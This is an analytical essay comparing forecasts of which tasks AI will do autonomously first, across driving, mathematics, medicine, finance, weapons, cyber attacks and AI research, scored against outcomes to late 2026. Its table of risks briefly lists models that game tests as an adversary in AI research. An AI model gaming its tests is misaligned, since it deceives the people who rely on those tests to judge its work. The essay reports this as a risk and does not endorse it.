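Brooks expected that before driverless cars could handle ordinary city streets, companies would run them in special lanes, with marked stops and zones without human drivers. Companies did restrict the area, the weather and sometimes the hours in which the cars drove, but they left the streets as they were. The stages he described resemble the way mines were automated. They didn't occur in cities, probably because a taxi company doesn't control the road. Brooks wrote in a reply to a reader that giving driverless cars their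 own space means taking it from someone else.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) disputes that Waymo's service is truly driverless because remote staff advise the cars, though he concedes that the San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he expected eight years later. He cites a belief that staff advise the cars every few miles, but Waymo's Californian figures for the summer of 2026 imply one stop for remote help about every 200 miles. An unsupervised service can still have a control room, so by that standard his predicted date was far too late.

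Brooks's other dates have held up well, but a "no earlier than" date is easy to satisfy. It is correct even if the event never happens, and can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored the last of his predictions dated before 2030, some before they were due. He saw no real progress towards robots that carry parcels from a van into a house or help elderly people wash and get out of bed. Company executives did much worse, because they were too optimistic. Of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that Brooks collected in 2017, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Amazon's early promise of drone delivery was also too optimistic.

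Brooks's history also helps explain why so many people expected motorways to come first. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself 20 km on a public motorway at 90 km/h, with people on board. Motorways did come first in demonstrations, as their structure suggested, but not in unsupervised service.

Brooks attributes much of the delay between demonstration and use to the ordinary pace of adoption. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread at scale, and hardware longer. If the pace of adoption were the main influence, arrival dates would depend more on when a technology first worked than on where it was used. But the number of people using OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, grew more than fivefold in half a year, which counts against the estimate for software.

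### Human difficulty and Moravec's paradox

There are two simpler alternatives to forecasting from domain structure. One is the rule that machines will first do what people find easy. The other, Moravec's paradox, is nearly the opposite, with abstract reasoning coming before perception and movement.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described the pattern in 1988, explained it by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, slow and mostly conscious, so its steps are easier to write down. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on the difficulty of describing unconscious skills: "We can know more than we can tell."

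How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to how soon AI will do it. Surgeons and research mathematicians both train for a decade or more, but AI has proved major theorems and doesn't operate on patients. Truck drivers can qualify in weeks, but nearly all trucks still have a human driver. The forecasts in the 2016 survey look much like a ranking by human difficulty. They were less than six years for folding laundry as fast as a shop employee and more than 43 years for mathematical research. Ten years later, Brooks judged the grasping in humanoid robot companies' videos too slow to be useful.

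Moravec's paradox does better here, since it predicts that computers would prove theorems before they could do laundry or wire a house. But it gets other cases wrong. Children learn to talk and to name the things they see before they start school, and computers became good at both well before they could plan a research project. The paradox also can't rank physical jobs, so it doesn't explain why Amazon's robots carried shelves years before they filled them, or why automation came to mines before city streets.

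Moravec's paradox and ease of checking both suggest that machines should manage mathematics early, because a proof is abstract and easy to check. Their predictions differ for planning a research project. Moravec's paradox suggests that machines should manage it early, because it is abstract and takes years to learn, but it is also hard to check, which suggests that they should manage it late. The models that Epoch AI tested in autumn 2026 still planned research below its employee standard, so ease of checking is the better guide in this case, although messiness could also explain the result.

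### When new methods change what is easy

The table brings together the forecasts that compared tasks or settings.

| Forecast | Reason given or implied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, 2003: routine tasks first | Someone can write the rules | Right for decades of office and factory work |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: turning across traffic resists automation | Nobody can write the rules | Wrong about feasibility by 2010, right about service until 2020 |
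| National Research Council, 2005: software points out targets before it acts alone | Foliage, light and weather | Mostly right |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: drivers before writers and mathematicians | Creativity is a bottleneck | Right about taxis, wrong about creativity |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey: trucks long before mathematics | None given; resembles human difficulty | Mathematics advanced far faster |
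| Rajkumar, 2017: bounded areas first, trucks a logical candidate | Controlled surroundings | Right about areas, wrong about trucks |
| Brooks, 2018: fixed stops before free choice | Cities would adapt to the cars | Wrong about the order |
| Brooks, 2018: home robots late | Steps, clutter and narrow paths | Right so far |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey: house wiring before theorems | None given | Wrong |

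The forecasts about foliage, cluttered homes and bounded areas did well, because these features affect how hard it is for any machine to sense or move. The worst forecasts were about driving in traffic, creative work and mathematics, where the obstacle was a limit of the methods of the time. Levy and Murnane's argument about driving was sound for software that follows written rules, but it stopped applying once software could learn from examples, even though traffic was as cluttered as before.

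Mathematics became easier for machines in a similar way. Theorems were as abstract in 2016 as they are now, but few were in a form that a computer could check, and language models could not yet write proofs. Proof-checking software and training on verified answers made mathematics one of the first subjects where AI surpassed most experts, though researchers had thought it would take 40 years.

New hardware can have the same effect. Brooks forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he reports that progress on them has been very slow. Meanwhile, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles. A forecaster who assumed that warehouse picking required human-like hands would have expected it to take longer to automate than it did.

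Forecasters can reduce this error by recording which method they assumed for each rating. Some obstacles are the same for any method. A truck at 29 m/s needs about 155 m to stop whether its software follows rules or learns from examples, and a new diet takes years to test no matter who invents it. But being unable to write down the rules is an obstacle only for software that follows rules. Small exceptions already in use can show that a rating based on that obstacle will soon be out of date. In 2003, for example, a neural network had already been reading handwritten cheques for years.

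## Forecasts about the first high-stakes uses of AI agents

Forecasters disagree about which high-stakes jobs AI agents will do first, and few base their forecasts on how tractable each job is. Fisher and colleagues call an action safety-critical if its failure could kill someone or cause significant damage to property or the environment. Some forecasts also cover less direct dangers, such as AI research that speeds up until people can no longer manage the results.

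### AI research first

The best-known forecast has AI research as the first high-stakes use of agents. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company that trains agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 in the scenario, the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Overall AI progress is about 25% faster, because about half of it comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. AI takes over the research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year.

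Competition drives this order. The company wants to stay ahead of China and its American rivals, and each part of research it automates helps it automate the next. Ease of checking matters less in the scenario, but it does affect how well the agents do different tasks. By January 2027, they design and run experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but they choose which experiments to run only as well as a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

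In the AI 2027 scenario, training agents to write code and browse the web also makes them good hackers, but the Pentagon adopts them slowly because of its procurement process. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking will scare people before AI bioterrorism does, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding.

The forecasters have revised their dates several times. When they published the AI 2027 scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder"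 from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had based their forecast dates mainly on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledge that this method has a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough. They therefore switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

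In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they now think has already happened. They may be right to change their minds so quickly, but a model that recently gave this speed-up such low odds is a shaky basis for the new forecast.

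### Weapons, hacking and slow adoption

An older forecast put weapons first. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers who thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades". They had in mind armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. Their main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists would eventually buy them on the black market.

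The letter says little about how hard it is to recognise a person in a cluttered street. CSIS found that, eleven years later, drones in Ukraine still needed people for part of each attack. The researchers were probably right about the feasibility of autonomous weapons and too confident about how soon armies would use them.

The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, gives its strongest evidence of real-world harm from capable agents in hacking, though it doesn't predict which serious use will come first. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their operations, and an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major security competition. The report also found that AI could not yet reliably run long attacks on its own, though this may no longer be true of newer models.

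Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all serious uses to arrive slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy as separate stages. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so they expect economic transformation to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

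"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption will be especially slow in safety-critical uses. One of its examples is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the medical records company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already noticed the problem. The example is as much evidence that ease of checking affects adoption as it is that stakes do, because the hospitals' trouble began with a test that measured the wrong thing.

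Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving fast but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and ask whether simulations or different rules could shorten the trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, which is close to the claim that a domain's structure shapes which autonomous uses arrive first.

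### The structure of five high-stakes areas

The table gives rough ratings for the areas that come up most often in these forecasts, and for finance, where automated decisions have the longest history. The ratings vary more within each area than between areas.

| Area | Sensing | Clutter | Checking one action | Undoing a mistake | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Easy: code and logs | Floods of harmless alerts | Easy to confirm a flaw, hard to show none remain | A blocked account, yes; stolen data, no | Constant |
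| AI research | Easy: code and results | Many plausible but weak ideas | Easy for code, hard for research plans | Usually possible | Spies, and models that game tests |
| Medicine | Easy for scans, hard for symptoms | Illnesses that resemble one another | Days to years | Sometimes | Few, mostly people seeking drugs |
| Finance | Easy: prices and accounts | Random price movements | Instant for payments, years for investments | Rarely, once money has moved | Constant |
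| Military decisions | Easy for missiles, hard for people | Civilians and decoys | Often impossible | No | Constant |

### Computer security

Attackers can use unreliable agents sooner than defenders can. An attacker can immediately tell whether an attack has worked, while a defender can never be sure that no way in remains. Attackers can also tolerate more failures. Suppose an agent succeeds against 1% of the organisations it targets. If it tries 1,000, it will get into ten on average and is almost certain to get into at least one. A defensive agent that stops 99% of attacks lets the same 1% through, which its owner would consider a disaster.

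Attackers don't need anybody's permission, and they don't bear the harm they cause. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for four to six decisions per campaign. The operators still had to check the agent's results, because some of the passwords it reported didn't work. This was a nearly unsupervised use of an agent in an area with very high stakes.

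Cyber defenders have automated the actions that are easiest to reverse. Security software has long quarantined suspicious files without human approval, because someone can restore a harmless file later. Automatic code repairs are harder to trust. In the final of a Pentagon contest in August 2025, AI systems working without human help found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. These results came from a contest, though, and a company that installs repairs automatically risks breaking something its customers depend on.

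### AI research

Evidence from AI companies is mixed. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research overall by October. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so only about one in eight came close to unsupervised work.

The 88% figure is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets. If all code changes used to take equally long, and people now spent as long as ever on that 88% and no time on the rest, coding would be only about 14% faster. If steering an agent took a tenth of the time that writing the code used to take, and the other assumptions still held, coding would be about 11 times faster. Even that might not speed up research much if researchers had to wait for experiments to finish. Google's finding about research as a whole is therefore better evidence of research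 speed than the share of code changes.

AP (2026) summarised METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR compared the pace with Anthropic's historical rate, would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74), which puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

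This estimate was the biggest reason for their new dates, and outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

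Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so tests of the models help less than they used to. Agents still do badly on open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Work in AI research is thus divided as it is in other software work, with agents writing much of the code and people still deciding what is worth studying.

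### Medicine

Autonomous diagnosis began with a narrow task. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and needs no doctor to interpret the result. An assistant takes two photographs of each eye. The program either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year, and it prompts for new photographs if the first ones are poor.

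The program's setting is among the most orderly in medicine. A chin rest holds the patient still, the camera always takes the same views, and the program looks for one disease. Fisher and colleagues point out that designers often limit a system's tasks so that it needs less supervision, and this program is a good example.

In the trial that led to its approval, the program detected 87% of patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, it will find about 87, miss about 13 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test may catch many of the missed cases in time. Yet the program spread slowly. Wu and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2023 finding only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of test, although 38 million Americans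 have diabetes. Clinics have to buy a camera, train staff and get paid for the test, and better software doesn't make any of that easier.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. A doctor originally chose each treatment, so the system only has to decide whether anything has changed. It may miss a change if the patient forgets to mention a new symptom.

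Under the pilot's rules, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue them alone. Even if all 250 are correct, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 1.2%. Doctronic also reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and doctors can make the same mistakes as the system.

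These two uses are high-stakes because a missed eye disease can cause blindness and a wrong medicine can kill. Both came into use while general diagnosis still needed a doctor and surgical robots were being tested on pig organs.

### Finance

For decades, computers have bought and sold shares without human approval. Prices arrive as clean data, a program can check in microseconds whether an order is within its limits, and the result shows up in the accounts the same day. Banks also let software decline suspicious card payments immediately, because the customer can try again.

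These systems follow much narrower rules than a language-model agent, which might read a company's accounts, form an opinion and invest. Such an agent may not find out for years whether the investment was sound, and even a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Losses can be enormous throughout finance, but only the parts with quick, reliable checks run without supervision, and they have done so for a long time. Finance also accounted for few of the agents' actions in Anthropic's study.

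### Military decisions

Automatic missile defences are already in service, while people still approve most attacks on targets that are hard to identify, though their review can be cursory. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that analysts examine each target independently.

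If the officers were right, software had a large part in some of the most serious decisions anyone can make, in a cluttered city where there was hardly any way to check the results. A forecast based on the domain's structure or its stakes would not have predicted this. But a war had created demand for more targets than analysts could find, and the people harmed by mistakes had no say in whether the software was used.

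Decisions to use nuclear weapons will probably be the last to be automated, because of both the domain's structure and its stakes: there is almost no data from real attacks, and nobody can undo a launch. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

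### Structure against stakes

Structure and stakes predict different things where a serious task is easy to check, or where a harmless one is hard to check.

| Task | Prediction from structure | Prediction from stakes | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share trading | Early | Late | Routine for decades |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Early | Late | Authorised in 2018, spread slowly |
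| Renewing routine prescriptions | Fairly early | Late | Pilot in one American state |
| Planning a research project | Late | Early | Below Epoch AI's employee standard |

A domain's structure predicts which tasks AI will do autonomously first better than it predicts which of them will be high-stakes. AI retinal screening was authorised two years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public, and well before software agents did much work alone. Research planning is the clearest case where structure fails to predict the stakes, because a bad plan harms nobody until someone carries it out.

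The stakes of a use predict how quickly it spreads better than they predict when it first appears. Autonomous retinal screening was still rare a few years after authorisation, while coding agents, whose mistakes are usually reversible, spread across the software industry within about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly writing about this kind of spread, so an early pilot doesn't refute their argument. The structure of the domain is a better guide to when a hospital will first use an autonomous system, but most hospitals will probably take much longer to adopt it if patients could die.

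This comparison rests on a table of only four rows, and hindsight may have influenced which tasks are in it. In addition, high stakes slow adoption only if the system's user stands to lose from its errors, and a criminal hacker usually doesn't.

### Easy checks and wide effects

An AI use can pass every check on its individual actions even when those actions are dangerous together. On 6 May 2010, a trading program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, its instructions were to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders' programs began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share prices plunged within minutes before mostly recovering. Every order followed the program's instructions, so a check on single orders would have found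 nothing wrong.

In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike passed a faulty automatic check and crashed about 8.5 million computers. Neither system was an AI agent, but each did harm because it repeated a small action faster or more widely than people could follow.

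Shared software adds to the problem. Suppose 1,000 clinics use different programs, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. About ten clinics will have a fault in a typical year, and the others can take those clinics' patients. If all the clinics use the same program, none will have a fault in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 will have one at once. The average number of faults per year is the same in both cases, and an inspector who visits one clinic can't tell which case applies.

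If regulators and customers mainly judge single actions, they will give early approval to uses in which each action looks low-stakes, even if the combined effect is large. AI research may be the most serious example. A test can show in seconds whether a code change works, and a company can reverse the change the same day, so letting agents make thousands of changes looks like a low-stakes decision. Their combined effect on the pace of AI development could matter far more. That effect is hard to measure even with access to the company's records, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times shows.

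There are two good objections. First, people can often limit the total effect of many actions even when they can't predict it. Exchanges now pause trading after sharp falls, and a software company can send an update to 1% of its customers before the rest. Limits like these could make many agents much safer, although it's less clear what a company should limit when the danger is the speed of its own research. Second, some dangerous uses also arrived where single actions were hard to check. Lavender is one, if the officers' account is accurate. An army at war may accept a difficulty in checking that a bank would not. Easy checks on single actions are therefore one route to dangerous early uses, most likely in peacetime and in businesses that answer to customers or regulators.

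### Observations that would count against each forecast

Few of these forecasts came with a clear test. The dates and observations below are proposed tests, chosen so that each forecast could be proved wrong within a reasonable time.

| Forecast | By | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | End of 2027 | Leading companies still depend on human researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed development |
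| Alexander: hacking alarms people before bioterrorism does | End of 2028 | An AI-assisted biological attack prompts emergency measures before any AI-run hacking does |
| Open letter of 2015: cheap autonomous weapons spread widely | July 2035 | No army or armed group regularly uses drones that choose human targets by themselves |
| International AI Safety Report: hacking is a leading near-term danger | End of 2027 | Investigators of major attacks find that AI did little of the work |
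| Narayanan and Kapoor: safety-critical uses spread slowly | End of 2030 | Most American hospitals let AI diagnose or prescribe without a doctor across many illnesses |
| Kapoor and colleagues: a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks | End of 2027 | Reviewers accept agents' research papers about as often as those of human experts |
| Structure: narrow, checkable medical tasks come first | End of 2030 | Unsupervised general diagnosis becomes routine before unsupervised prescription renewal |
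| Dangerous uses come first where only single actions are easy to check | End of 2030 | Most serious accidents with agents come from single decisions that nobody could check |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast can be checked first, but its exception for a deliberate slowdown could make it hard to score. If companies pause for a few months in 2027, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about whether the pause was long enough to matter. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and no single outcome can show that a probability near one half was wrong. Kapoor and colleagues' forecast is more practical to test because they plan to repeat their research evaluations regularly with newer models and can publish the reviewers' verdicts each time.
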